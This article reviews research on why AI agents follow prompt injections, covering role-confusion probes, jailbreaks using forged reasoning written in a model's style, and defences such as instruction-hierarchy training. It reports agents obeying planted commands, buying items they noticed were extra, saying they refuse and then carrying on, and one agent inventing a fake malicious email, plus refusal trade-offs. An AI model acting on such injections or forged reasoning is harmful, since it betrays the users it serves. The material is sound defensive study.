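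Some of the pages told visitors to follow a link and enter sensitive details that had nothing to do with the task. The attack counted as a success if the visitor, human or agent, did both. It worked on 38% of the people and in 38% of the attempts by agents running GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The rate was 28% for DeepSeek and about 5% or less for the other three agents. People therefore did no better than the worst agents on the closest thing to a fair test of a planted instruction.

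The researchers also hid commands in the small print of a privacy policy that appeared before the visitor could finish. This attack worked on 90% of people and between 18% and 74% of agents, but the two figures measure different things. An agent failed if it carried out the command in the policy, while a person failed by accepting the policy and then entering inappropriate details when prompted. All but one of the 39 participants accepted it, presumably without reading much of it, which was careless but isn't the same as obeying a command hidden in the text.

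These results probably make people look more gullible than they are. Participants gave away an invented person's details for $3, so they had little reason to worry. They also finished every task, while OpenAI's Operator, the most cautious agent, finished between 26% and 51% because it often stopped or asked for confirmation. The pages asked visitors for details they believed they were entitled to use, whereas an assistant who reads the password-reset email must decide whether a stranger may have someone else's mail.

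### Shared weaknesses and machine weaknesses

People and agents both often miss choices that a website has made for them. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 dark patterns on 22 people and six agents. Only a third of the people unticked a preselected box that worked against them, and none of the four general-purpose models did. The two agents built specifically for computer use stopped to ask the user. Many people and agents also fell for trick questions and missed buried information.

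Persuasion can work better on people than on agents. Chen and colleagues built pages that used emotional language to sell a paid membership, and about two-thirds of people signed up, compared with at most 3% of agents. The agents had a form to complete and mostly ignored the sales pitch. When the membership was already switched on, agents left it on in 74% to 100% of cases. The paper gives both 77% and 36% as the figure for people, so it doesn't establish whether people were more likely to switch it off.

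People and agents differ most clearly in what they do after noticing a mistake. In one task designed by Tang and colleagues, the website slipped an extra item into the shopping cart. About 70% of people spotted it and took it out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet noted the duplicate in its reasoning but went to the checkout anyway. The other three general-purpose models also bought the extra item, though the two dedicated computer-use agents did not. Only about 11 people working alone were tested on each trick, so the human percentages are rough.

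Agents can also miss a warning because the scaffold left it out. Some agents will also obey a stranger who gives almost no explanation, as Anthropic's Computer Use did with the refrigerator post on Reddit. This is the failure most likely to be unique to machines, and the one researchers most need to test on people.

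## How a model decides who is speaking

The Reddit post that sent Anthropic's agent to a fake refrigerator site gave hardly any reason for its instruction. A shopper reading it would have known it came from a stranger, because people receive forum posts, requests from an employer and their own thoughts in different ways. A language model receives all of them in one sequence of text, with only role tags to show where each part came from.

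Ye and colleagues argue that models rely on these tags much less than developers intend, and infer the source of a passage mostly from how it sounds. On this account, a model can give a web page the same authority as a user if the page reads like a user's request. They call this role confusion, and it would explain how an agent can obey a stranger without being persuaded.

### Where role tags came from

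GPT-3, released in 2020, might have responded to "What is 1+1?" with "What is 2+2?", because it continued whatever text it received. Ye and colleagues recount how people got useful answers by writing their prompts as a dialogue, with "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it. In 2022 ChatGPT turned these labels into formal tags that only the software can insert. Developers later added tags for tool results and for the reasoning that many models write before they answer.

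In ordinary conversations, the tags and the wording nearly always agree. Text in user tags tends to look like questions and requests, and text in reasoning tags like analysis. A model can therefore learn to tell the roles apart from either cue, without learning to prefer the tag.

### Measuring the perceived role

The same overlap makes it hard to measure what a model has learned. A classifier trained on real conversations might only learn to spot questions, which would reveal nothing about the tags. Ye and colleagues avoided this by taking 250 passages of web text, each 1,024 tokens long, and placing every passage inside each of five tags in turn: system, user, reasoning, reply and tool. The five copies of a passage differed only in their tags.

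The researchers then ran the copies through a model and recorded its hidden states. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a model computes for a token at each layer, or stage, of its processing, and it reflects the earlier text as well as the token itself. They trained a linear classifier, which they call a role probe, to predict the tag from the hidden state *h*. For each role *r*, the probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*, giving a score *s*<sub>r</sub> = *w*<sub>r</sub>·*h* + *b*<sub>r</sub>. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

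P(user | *h*) = exp(*s*<sub>user</sub>) / Σ<sub>r</sub> exp(*s*<sub>r</sub>)

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constants *b* until the correct tag usually gets the highest probability. Ye and colleagues call P(user | *h*) the token's Userness. They define Toolness, Systemness and CoTness the same way, with CoTness being the probability that a token belongs to the model's own reasoning, or chain of thought. The researchers left out the hidden states of the tags themselves, so the probe had to rely on how the tags affect the hidden states of the words inside them. They also added filler text so that the probe couldn't identify a role by its position.

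High Userness means that a token's hidden state resembles the states that user tags produce, at least in the respects the probe measures. Ye and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that two separate features could overlap in those respects, so high Userness doesn't prove that the model has a single internal marker for "the user said this".

### Wording outweighs the tag

The researchers first tried the probe on a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness with the correct tags and 83% without tags. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning still averaged 85%. Although the probe had learned only from tags, it was responding to the style of the writing.

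Researchers then took user messages from 200 real conversations, had each of four open models write its own replies, and put each entire conversation inside tool tags. If the tags determined the perceived role, the users' messages should have had almost no Userness.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
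| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tool tags lowered Userness by 3 to 12 percentage points, but the wording mattered far more. The models' own replies were even harder to relabel, and still scored 85% to 98% as replies when placed inside tool tags.

Ye and colleagues planted commands in 100 Wikipedia pages, and the commands averaged 51% Userness and 33% Toolness. The 76% to 88% in the table comes from ordinary messages in conversations that contain nothing else, so it overstates how much a typical injection resembles the user.

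Position, like wording, can mislead a model. In gpt-oss-20b, Systemness depended mainly on position. Untagged text at the very beginning scored close to 100%, while a genuine system message that began at the hundredth token scored about 5%. This may help explain why a developer's instructions have less effect in a long context.

Role confusion can also occur without an attacker. Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Anthropic's Claude writes something that sounds like a user's command and later acts on it as though the user had sent it. An agent that does this can approve its own action when a person was supposed to authorise it.

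### Userness and obedience

Ye and colleagues tested whether Userness predicts what an agent does by asking an agent running gpt-oss-20b to summarise Wikipedia pages. Each page contained the same command to send out a file of simulated credentials. The researchers varied only the text around the command, using 212 templates. Some templates attributed the command to the user or to a tool, while others imitated the tag formats of different models or gave no clue to the source.

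Across 1,000 attempts, the agent sent the file 2% of the time in the lowest band of Userness and 70% of the time in the highest. The researchers measured Userness over the words of the command alone, before the agent responded. The command never changed, so the difference must come from its surroundings.

Templates that named the user as the source made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. A human assistant who read in a stranger's email that the next sentence came from the boss would want to check that claim, and would probably be suspicious of it. In gpt-oss-20b, the same kind of claim made the command's hidden states more like those of real user text.

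Such templates might make better attacks for some other reason, so Ye and colleagues fitted a statistical model that accounted for the role each template declared. Userness still predicted success. Among templates declaring the same role, a rise of ten percentage points in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8 (a log-odds coefficient of 6.01).

### Why an absurd reason can work

The most direct evidence about implausible instructions comes from text that a model misidentifies as its own reasoning. A reasoning model works through a problem and then acts on its conclusions. It would gain little from reasoning if it had to re-examine every conclusion as if it came from a stranger.

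Ye and colleagues exploited this by having another AI model write false reasoning, in the target's style, that concluded a forbidden request was allowed. They added it to a user's message and tested six OpenAI models on 313 harmful requests. The requests alone succeeded at most 4% of the time. With the false reasoning, they succeeded between 17% and 52% of the time on the three GPT-5 models and more than 80% of the time on the other three.

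The researchers then tried false reasoning with absurd justifications, such as that the model could help because the user was wearing a green shirt or had a lucky coin. These worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. But when the researchers had the false reasoning rewritten in ordinary prose with the same argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, replacing a single two-word phrase typical of the model's reasoning reduced the success rate to 42%.

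The probe readings followed the same pattern. In gpt-oss-20b, the false reasoning averaged 79% CoTness, higher than the 68% for the model's real reasoning, and fell to 29% after rewriting. So the models responded strongly to a change of style that most readers would barely notice, and hardly at all to the quality of the argument. They could presumably have recognised that a green shirt is irrelevant if they had assessed the statement as someone else's claim, but they mistook it for their own reasoning and acted on it without examining it.

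The password-reset email would work slightly differently. Users are entitled to make odd requests without explaining them, so an agent that mistook the email for its user's request could comply even if it noticed that the request was strange. The experiment with absurd reasons doesn't test this, because it concerned harmful requests from users and the justifications attached to them. The 1,000 agent attempts don't test it either, because they all used the same command. A direct test would vary both the Userness of an emailed command and its plausibility.

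Role confusion could also explain why the simplest Reddit posts worked best on Anthropic's agent. That remains a guess, because outside researchers can't read the hidden states of Anthropic's models.

### Does role confusion cause the obedience?

A measurement can predict an outcome without capturing its cause. In June 2026 Owain Mogford, a professional AI security tester, compared the role probe to a thermometer, which can show that a patient is ill even though cooling the thermometer would not cure the patient. Using one consumer graphics card, gpt-oss-20b and 16 harmful requests, Mogford reproduced the direction of the main results and then tried to change the model's hidden states without changing the text.

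Pushing the hidden states along the probe's reasoning direction barely affected the attacks. Pushing them along a direction built from the difference between successful and refused attacks also had little effect, so the method may have been too weak to change anything. Mogford then replaced the hidden states of the false reasoning with those of the rewritten version. The attacks' success rate fell from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size reduced it just as much.

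Mogford left the question open and gave two reasons for doubt. About 95% of the difference between the original and rewritten text lay outside the directions that the probe uses to tell roles apart. CoTness also stopped predicting success when Mogford compared only texts in the same style.

One of the paper's authors replied that the probe's directions are measurements taken downstream of the cause. The causal argument depends on the design of the 1,000 attempts. The researchers measured Userness first, so obedience can't have caused it. Any third factor would have to respond to both real tags and false declarations, and also affect whether the agent complies. The author argued that such a factor would amount to the perceived role or part of it. He or she conceded that the experiments on reasoning style are harder to interpret, because rewriting a passage changes many things at once.

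This is a good argument, but it assumes that the declarations influence the agent only by changing the perceived role. A declaration might also lead the agent to obey a command more often by making it stand out from a long web page.

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) reports stronger tests carried out at Microsoft, with results that depended on the model. In gpt-oss-20b, successful injections had higher Userness than failed ones at all twelve layers examined. Altering the hidden states along the line between user and tool text also changed how often attacks succeeded, which is direct evidence of causation. In Qwen3-30B, Userness didn't predict success, and altering the hidden states in the same way had no effect. Altering them along a different direction, which Russinovich computed by comparing injections the model followed with injections it resisted, changed the success rate.

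Qwen3-30B is also one of the four models in which Ye and colleagues found that wording outweighs tags. A model can therefore confuse roles in this sense without that confusion determining whether it obeys. Even in gpt-oss-20b, Russinovich found that the injected text usually looked more like tool text than the legitimate record beside it did. Successful injections looked more like user text than failed ones did, but they could succeed without looking more like user text than the rest of the email or page.

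Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested an adapted role probe on two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They measured Systemness instead of Userness and compared 2,000 attacks on each model with 1,000 harmless texts. They reported AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On Qwen, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 for successful attacks and 0.63 for failed ones. On Gemma, it was 0.80 for successful attacks and 0.76 for failed ones.

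These results agree with the idea that successful attacks look more like privileged text, but only weakly on Gemma. To get enough successes, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with reworded versions that presented the instruction as authoritative. The reworded versions made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma. The authoritative wording could have raised both Systemness and the success rate without one causing the other.

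Models can represent the difference between a command and a quotation when nobody is trying to disguise it. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this by presenting the same sum either as a request to carry out or as a note to summarise. A probe distinguished the two cases with an AUROC of about 0.92 in both Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, even when the researchers swapped the quotation marks that had accompanied each case in training.

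Yu and colleagues then edited this signal in Qwen while the model was choosing a tool. Edits at layers 8 to 16 never changed the choice, but edits at layers 18 to 22 changed it in 82% to 98% of cases. The signal was therefore present well before it could affect the action. The prompts explained what to do with the text and didn't impersonate anyone, so the results don't show whether the signal would survive a deliberate imitation of the user.

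### Perceiving the source or recognising the attack

Ye and colleagues, following earlier work by Wang and colleagues, distinguish two ways a model can resist an injection. It can perceive the source, identifying the command as part of a web page and ignoring it regardless of its content. Or it can recognise the attack, because requests to upload secret files resemble attacks it saw in training. The researchers call this second way memorisation.

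When an attack is familiar, an agent that recognises where an instruction comes from is hard to tell apart from one that relies on memorised attacks. Suppose an agent asked only to summarise the inbox finds one email demanding passwords and another telling it to forward the user's holiday photos. It will ignore both demands if it recognises that they come from the emails and not the user, but if it relies on memorised attacks, it may catch the first and obey the second.

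Ye and colleagues conclude that current models depend mainly on memorisation. They point to models that score almost perfectly on fixed sets of attacks but fail against people who keep revising their attacks. Their own plain injections, which almost always failed against every model except gpt-oss-20b, also fit this explanation. But gpt-oss-120b, which resisted them, scored 85% Userness for user messages in tool tags, almost as high as gpt-oss-20b, so something other than recognising the source of the text seems to have protected it.

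The models may well refuse because they memorised known attacks, but the paper doesn't establish this. A model might also refuse because it judges the command harmful or irrelevant to the task, which would work on attacks it had never seen. The closed models are even harder to assess because the probes covered only four open models, with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. The evidence supports the conclusion that these four models were bad at distinguishing their own privileged text from untrusted input. Willison (2026) went further than this evidence allows, taking the research to confirm that models can't make the distinction.

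Gupta and Tembey's results offer some support for the idea that recognition matters. They also tested PIShield, a detector trained to tell whether a prompt contains an injection. It was better at spotting attacks that failed than attacks that succeeded, with AUROCs of 0.90 for failed attacks and 0.64 for successful ones on Qwen, and 0.98 and 0.82 on Gemma. Obvious attacks are probably easier for both the detector and the model to catch, so the attacks that succeed tend to be less obvious.

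Relying on recognition has drawbacks. A model that learns to distrust every request to upload a file will sometimes refuse its own user. Ye and colleagues report that the leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning, apparently by detecting that it doesn't sound like their own. This is still a judgement about style, so a better imitation might defeat it. The same judgement could also lead a model to disregard its genuine reasoning, which would make that reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model will do.

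### Attempts to separate instructions from data

Researchers were studying this separation before role probes existed. Ye and colleagues describe studies in which moving instructions between the system and user roles often left the model's output unchanged. Zverev and colleagues proposed a formal measure of how well models separate instructions from data, and found that they did it poorly. Wang and colleagues showed that a model trained to respect roles may learn a shortcut based on position. None of this work could establish whether a model had misread the source of an instruction or had read it correctly and ignored the ranking, which the probes were meant to determine.

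Many proposed remedies aim to make the source of text more obvious. Spotlighting marks untrusted text throughout, so the signal doesn't depend on a tag at the beginning. StruQ and SecAlign train models to ignore instructions in the data, which is similar to training on the instruction hierarchy. Jatmo trains a separate model for each task, so the model needs no instructions and an attacker has nothing to hijack.

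Other methods change how the model receives each token. Instructional segment embedding, proposed by Wu and colleagues in 2024, supplies the role as an extra input with each token. It raised accuracy under attack by an average of up to 15.75% and 18.68% on two sets of tests, according to results quoted in a comment on *A Mechanistic Explanation of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*. ASIDE rotates the numbers that represent data tokens, so the same word is represented differently in an instruction than in data such as an email.

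Russinovich tested some of these defences on gpt-oss-20b against attacks that a program revised up to six times. The attacks succeeded 67% of the time without a defence, 59% with spotlighting and 16% with SecAlign. Russinovich's own method, CounterSteer, which subtracts a fixed direction from the hidden states of all tool text, lowered the rate to 17.5%. Training evidently protects a model much more than marking the text does. It is unknown whether SecAlign makes a model better at identifying the source of text or only widens the range of attacks it recognises, but role probes could test this.

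CounterSteer was less effective when the attacker changed only one detail of the agent's intended action, such as the recipient of a payment. Russinovich couldn't predict from the hidden states of the injected text whether such an attack would succeed. The outcome became predictable only as the model wrote the altered detail, typically about 1,300 characters into its output. By then the model had quoted the attacker's sentence in its own reasoning and adopted it. The sentence was now correctly tagged as reasoning, so reading the tags correctly would not have warned the model.

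Better role perception also wouldn't protect an agent from ordinary fraud. Pinchy, the agent in the Varonis tests, could have correctly classified the message from "Dan" as an email and still sent the passwords. Schneier (2026), in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, quotes the researchers' prediction that defence will remain a game of whack-a-mole until models achieve genuine role perception. A reader, Clive Robinson, objected in the comments that people have never had infallible role perception either, and suggested treating prompt injection like social engineering.

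## How training teaches models to comply

Even if a model could tell exactly which words came from a stranger, it would still have to learn not to obey them. People learn this from years of dealing with strangers. A model has to learn it in training, and may not, because following the instructions in the text usually earns a high score there.

### What each stage rewards

Developers typically train an agent's model in stages, starting with text prediction. The model reads a vast amount of text, and training adjusts it to give a higher probability to each token that comes next. When a web page contains an instruction, training teaches the model to predict whatever the author wrote after it. An answer often follows an exam question, and a software manual often gives a set-up step and then its result. The model can't act at this stage, so training doesn't reward obedience itself, but the model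 learns that compliance tends to follow instructions. It also learns what fraud looks like from the many phishing warnings it reads.

Developers next train the model to follow instructions, using sample conversations that pair a request with a good response. These samples affect how the model treats instructions inside a document. If a user pastes in a style guide and asks for an essay, a good response follows the guide. This training teaches the model to ignore an order in pasted text only if the developers include samples where ignoring it is the right response.

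The next stage is training on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the main model to produce responses that score well. People mostly prefer responses that do what the user asked, so this training pushes the model to comply. Developers also use this stage to teach refusals, which pushes the other way. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) notes that training to follow instructions can nudge models towards complying with malicious requests, while safety training often makes them too wary of harmless ones. Both pressures mainly concern the content of a request rather than who made it. A rater who sees only a user talking to an assistant never has to judge whether the assistant obeyed the wrong person.

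Developers also train agents with reinforcement learning on tasks that use tools. The model attempts a task many times, perhaps in a simulated computer, and earns a reward when it succeeds, for example when the program it wrote passes a set of tests. If the project's README lists steps for setting up the software, attempts that follow them pass more often, so training strengthens the habit of following such steps. The model earns nothing when it stops to ask whether the README's author had any authority. If none of the files is malicious, a gullible agent scores as well as a careful one.

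These are conclusions about what the rewards measure, and AI companies publish little about the tasks they use. But Wallace and colleagues provide some evidence that ordinary training produces compliant models. For comparison with their own method, they trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on sample responses and human feedback, but no examples of the instruction hierarchy. They report that it usually followed all instructions. When asked to translate into Spanish a passage that was a command to print a certain phrase, it printed the phrase, whereas the version trained on the hierarchy translated the command.

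### When following an instruction pays

Following instructions found in files is often the right policy, and a little arithmetic shows when it stops being right. Suppose an embedded instruction is legitimate with probability *p*. Following a legitimate one gains *b*, following a malicious one costs *c*, and ignoring either gains nothing. Following then pays on average when

*p*·*b* > (1 − *p*)·*c*

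For illustration, let the gain from following a legitimate instruction be *b* = 1 and the loss from following a malicious one be *c* = 20. If 99% of embedded instructions are legitimate, the expected gain is 0.99 and the expected loss is 0.20, so the agent should follow them. If only half are legitimate, the expected gain is 0.5 and the expected loss is 10, so it shouldn't. The agent should follow embedded instructions only if the legitimate share, *p*, is above *c*/(*b* + *c*), or about 95%.

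The README of a well-known software project is probably well above that line, while an inbox that accepts mail from anyone may be far below it. On this account, an agent obeys the password-reset email because training rewarded it for complying, and it keeps complying in a setting where that no longer works well.

Training may teach an even stronger habit of obeying than the 99% example suggests. If the training files contain no malicious instructions, the agent never incurs *c*, and following every instruction earns the most reward. The agent then has no incentive to learn that some actions are riskier than others. In an inbox, an unauthorised instruction to reply in Spanish does little damage, while one to forward every message could be disastrous. If *c* were 1,000 for forwarding the inbox, an agent would need to be 99.9% sure that the instruction was legitimate before following it.

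A person who doubted an instruction would ask the user about it. Suppose the instruction is legitimate with probability *p*, and following it gains *b* if it is legitimate and loses *c* if it isn't. Let *a* be the time and annoyance of asking. If the user always answers correctly, asking is worth *p*·*b* − *a*. That is better than following the instruction without asking when *a* is less than (1 − *p*)·*c*, and better than ignoring it when *a* is less than *p*·*b*. With *b* = 1, *c* = 20 and even odds that the instruction is legitimate, the agent should ask if *a* is less than 0.5. Even at 99%, it should ask if *a* is less than 0.20. But an automated training task may have no user to answer, and then asking only wastes a step.

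### Does the account fit the evidence?

The GPT-3.5 comparison fits this explanation because the model that had not been trained on examples of the hierarchy followed nearly every instruction. The payments in Zscaler's tests also fit, because the fake documentation page made paying look like the kind of routine step a coding agent learns to follow.

*When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues, however, that ordinary training already teaches models some distrust of tool text. Much modern training data consists of conversations with role tags, in which the model almost always follows the system message. A model trained on these conversations would learn to give more weight to system and user text than to tool text, even if its developers never tried to teach a hierarchy.

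Habit alone also can't easily explain why nearly every model resisted the plain web-page commands that Ye and colleagues tested. A model that treated every web page like a trusted README would have obeyed far more often. So habit is probably a better explanation for older models than for recent ones, and for attacks that look like part of the job than for blunt commands from strangers.

A direct test would be to train several copies of a model on the same tool tasks, varying the share of files that contain malicious instructions, and then give every copy the same inbox containing malicious emails. If the account is right, copies trained on a larger share of malicious files should obey fewer of those emails. They should also be more reluctant to follow honest READMEs, unless they have learned to tell honest instructions from malicious ones.

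### Training the habit away

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues tried to teach a model to distinguish legitimate instructions from illegitimate ones. For legitimate instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed them at different levels of the instruction hierarchy. They then trained the model to respond as though it had received the whole request at once. For illegitimate instructions, they trained it to respond as though it had never seen them. To produce realistic attacks, they used reinforcement learning to train another model to plant instructions in search results, rewarding it whenever it confused the target model.

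The trained model resisted attacks up to 63% better than the comparison model. It was also up to 34% better at resisting kinds of attack that the researchers had deliberately left out of its training, including instructions planted in the results of tools other than web search.

Wallace and colleagues recognised that a model that never followed lower-level instructions would be safe from prompt injection but much less useful. Their scheme treats a website link inviting the reader to click for a basketball score as a legitimate instruction. Yet they trained the model to ignore every instruction on a web page, which in effect set *p* to zero, and they listed this as something to refine. An agent that applied the same rule to a software project would ignore the instructions in its README.

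The model became somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests. It followed them almost as well as the comparison model on most tests, but did worse on two sets of harmless prompts that Wallace and colleagues had designed to look like attacks. One set contained questions about the system message, such as whether the assistant had a browser. They didn't expect ordinary users to notice the difference.

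OpenAI's main successor to this work is IH-Challenge, a set of training tasks released in March 2026. Each task pairs a simple rule from a high level of the hierarchy, such as keeping a PIN secret, with a lower-level message designed to make the model break that rule. An attacking model writes the message, tries it on the model in training and revises it based on the result. A short program then checks whether the response followed the rule.

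OpenAI kept the tasks simple because a model that fails a complicated one may have misunderstood the instructions rather than the hierarchy. It used a program as the judge because AI judges make mistakes. It also put harmless requests that look forbidden into some tasks and counted refusing them as a failure, so that the model couldn't earn rewards by refusing everything.

The researchers trained GPT-5 Mini on these tasks and compared it with the original.

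| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Following the hierarchy, average of 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Resisting OpenAI's own prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| Resisting CyberSecEval 2, a public test | 88% | 91% |
| Accepting harmless requests in IH-Challenge | 79% | 100% |
| Accepting harmless requests in TensorTrust, another test | 91% | 90% |
| Win rate in chat against OpenAI's older o1 model | 71% | 66% |
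| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The perfect score is especially relevant because that test's attacks are meant to make an agent send malicious emails or take other harmful actions. But the set of attacks is fixed, and performance on the public test improved by only three percentage points.

People who could revise their attacks still succeeded against the trained model, but less often than against the original. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI offered bounties to 127 remote workers to attack both models on IH-Challenge tasks. The workers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, although they made more attempts per task against the trained one. When the trained model also checked its own responses, their success rate fell to 7.1%. The tasks tested whether the models followed rules such as the one protecting the secret PIN, so these figures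 don't measure how often malicious emails would succeed.

The training also seems to have taught the model more than the researchers' formal rule for the hierarchy requires. Under that rule, the model should start with all possible responses and work down from the highest level. At each level, it should keep only the remaining responses that satisfy the instructions there, and ignore the level if none do. Taken literally, this rule would let the password-reset email through, since the email doesn't conflict with the request for a summary. The perfect score on email attacks suggests that the model learned something broader, such as a general distrust of instructions in tool text.

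### The price in refused requests

Training a model to be more suspicious can make it less helpful. The researchers trained another version without the tasks that penalise refusing harmless requests. Its average score for following the hierarchy rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the share of harmless requests it accepted fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. On a separate set of sensitive conversations, its helpfulness score fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

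With the illustrative values *b* = 1 and *c* = 20, the stricter model does better only if more than about 27% of the instructions it meets are malicious. It avoids following an extra 1.6% of malicious instructions, each with a harm of 20, but refuses an extra 11.9% of legitimate ones, each with a benefit of 1. The tests used deliberately difficult prompts, so the real percentages would differ, but an agent working mostly with honest documents could easily lose more from refusals than it gains in safety.

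*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (June 2026) describes a training method with a five-level hierarchy of rules, in which breaking a rule near the top counts for more than breaking one near the bottom. This brings something like *c* into training, although a rule's level is only a rough guide to how much damage breaking it does. For example, an agent that obeys an email telling it to empty a user's inbox may break no rule near the top.

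### The companies' written rules

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), models should weigh much the same factors as those in the inequality. A model should ask the user when a doubtful instruction could do serious harm, and it should judge how far to trust each source. A file of instructions for AI agents in the current project folder is probably more trustworthy than a stray text file in the downloads folder, and a random web page deserves no trust. The model should also consider how much the user knows about the text and how much control they have over it.

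In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to follow the security procedures on their company's internal wiki. An attacker has edited the page to include instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The user delegated authority to the page, so the assistant couldn't detect the problem just by checking who may give orders. OpenAI wants the assistant to notice that these steps contradict normal security practice and ask for confirmation before doing anything.

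OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the document is now organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision updates the rules on which instructions apply and adds guidance on using context to work out what people want. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

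*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, gives weight to instructions from Claude's "principals": Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users. Tool results, documents, search results and reports from other copies of Claude that it has put to work are "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude shouldn't follow them directly, but should consider the fact that the email contains them when deciding how to carry out its principals' wishes. Anthropic treats the constitution as the final authority on Claude's behaviour and wants all its other training to be consistent with it.

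Anthropic also asks Claude to follow some strange, unexplained instructions if they come from the right source. An airline might tell its customer service assistant never to discuss the weather. A new employee would guess that the airline didn't want to seem to be predicting delays, and Anthropic wants Claude to give businesses the same benefit of the doubt, though less of it as the potential harm increases. This is sensible because businesses rarely explain every rule, but it makes identifying the source more important. Role confusion might lead Claude to mistake a stranger's text for a business's instruction, and Claude has learned to accept odd, unexplained requests from businesses.

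Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always comply. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how often OpenAI's models followed the *Model Spec* on 596 prompts. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The prompts cover simple, everyday conversations, not agents or deliberate tricks, so a high score doesn't show that a model would ignore orders in an email.

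### Refusing in chat and complying in a browser

A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation can attempt them when it controls a browser. Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, wrote 100 harmful requests in two versions, one for a chatbot and one for a browser agent. The chatbot might have to write an email persuading someone to reveal their social security number, while the agent had to write and send it. GPT-4o attempted 12% of the requests as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent.

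Agents running GPT-4 Turbo attempted 67% of the requests, while those running Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 attempted 11% and 10%. Some agents wrote that they couldn't help and then carried on with the task.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether long text or access to tools could explain browser agents' compliance. Because these agents read long pages, the researchers put a Wikipedia article of about 25,000 tokens in front of the chat requests. This made Gemini 1.5 more compliant but had little effect on the other models. Giving the chatbots simulated tools, such as one for sending email, also made little difference. The researchers suspect that the models' safety training contained few examples of agents at work, where long text and tool use occur together. They didn't test this by retraining a model.

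Later studies found similar gaps. *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (Chiang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also compared web agents with the models they run on. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), the web agent in that study failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, all of which the same model refused when used alone. The survey also reports that Saha and colleagues found that turning a model into a coding agent raised the success rate of attacks by a factor of 1.6 on average. Andriushchenko and colleagues, also cited in the survey, found that leading models running as agents often complied with malicious requests even when nobody tried to trick them.

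Kumar and colleagues' tests show that a model can learn caution in one setting without applying it in another, so safe behavior in chat alone gives less assurance about how the model will act as an agent. A model may correctly explain in chat why the password-reset email is a fraud, yet still forward the messages when it is running as an agent. The tests don't measure obedience to strangers, because the harmful requests came from the user, who has authority to direct the agent.

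### An agent that invented an attack

Training may also lead an agent to expect attacks that aren't there. An engineer writing for madewithlove had set up Claude to read incoming email, sort it and send short summaries by phone. It once warned of an email containing a prompt injection, but the engineer searched the inbox and found no such email. The only message from around that time confirmed a registration for an online conference.

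The log showed that Claude had looked for its email-reading program in the wrong folder and made more than 25 pointless calls in about 90 seconds. When it finally fetched the message, the software showed it only the first part, which seemed to have an empty body. Claude was supposed to decode the body from the format Gmail uses. With nothing to decode, it made up an email, encoded it and then decoded it. The result looked like a genuine message containing a malicious instruction, and it named one of the engineer's real projects.

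The engineer's account describes a false alarm and no harmful action. Claude invented a prompt injection, even though newsletters and receipts are far more common in an inbox. The engineer suggests that training data is full of examples in which an agent reading email meets a prompt injection, so an attack may have been the most likely thing for the model to imagine. If so, in terms of the inequality, training led the model to underestimate *p* for an ordinary inbox.

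This is a guess, as the engineer acknowledges, because the log didn't include Claude's private reasoning. The email tool's instructions also contained warnings about suspicious messages, and those alone could have given the model the idea.

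## How agents judge whether a request is plausible

However it was trained, an agent has to judge each request as it arrives, usually with only the text in its context and the tools in its scaffold. A human secretary who opens the password-reset email also knows whether her employer has ever mentioned the sender and whether he usually handles his own passwords. She can ask him about it, and she could lose her job if she gets it wrong. If the message bothers her, she can leave it for later.

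In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (January 2026), Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue that this surrounding knowledge protects people. People are instinctively careful about actions that could go badly wrong or that they can't undo. They learn from past dealings who keeps promises and who cheats. Employers add procedures, approvals and a manager to consult. People also have what Schneier and Raghavan call an interruption reflex, which makes them stop and reconsider when something feels off.

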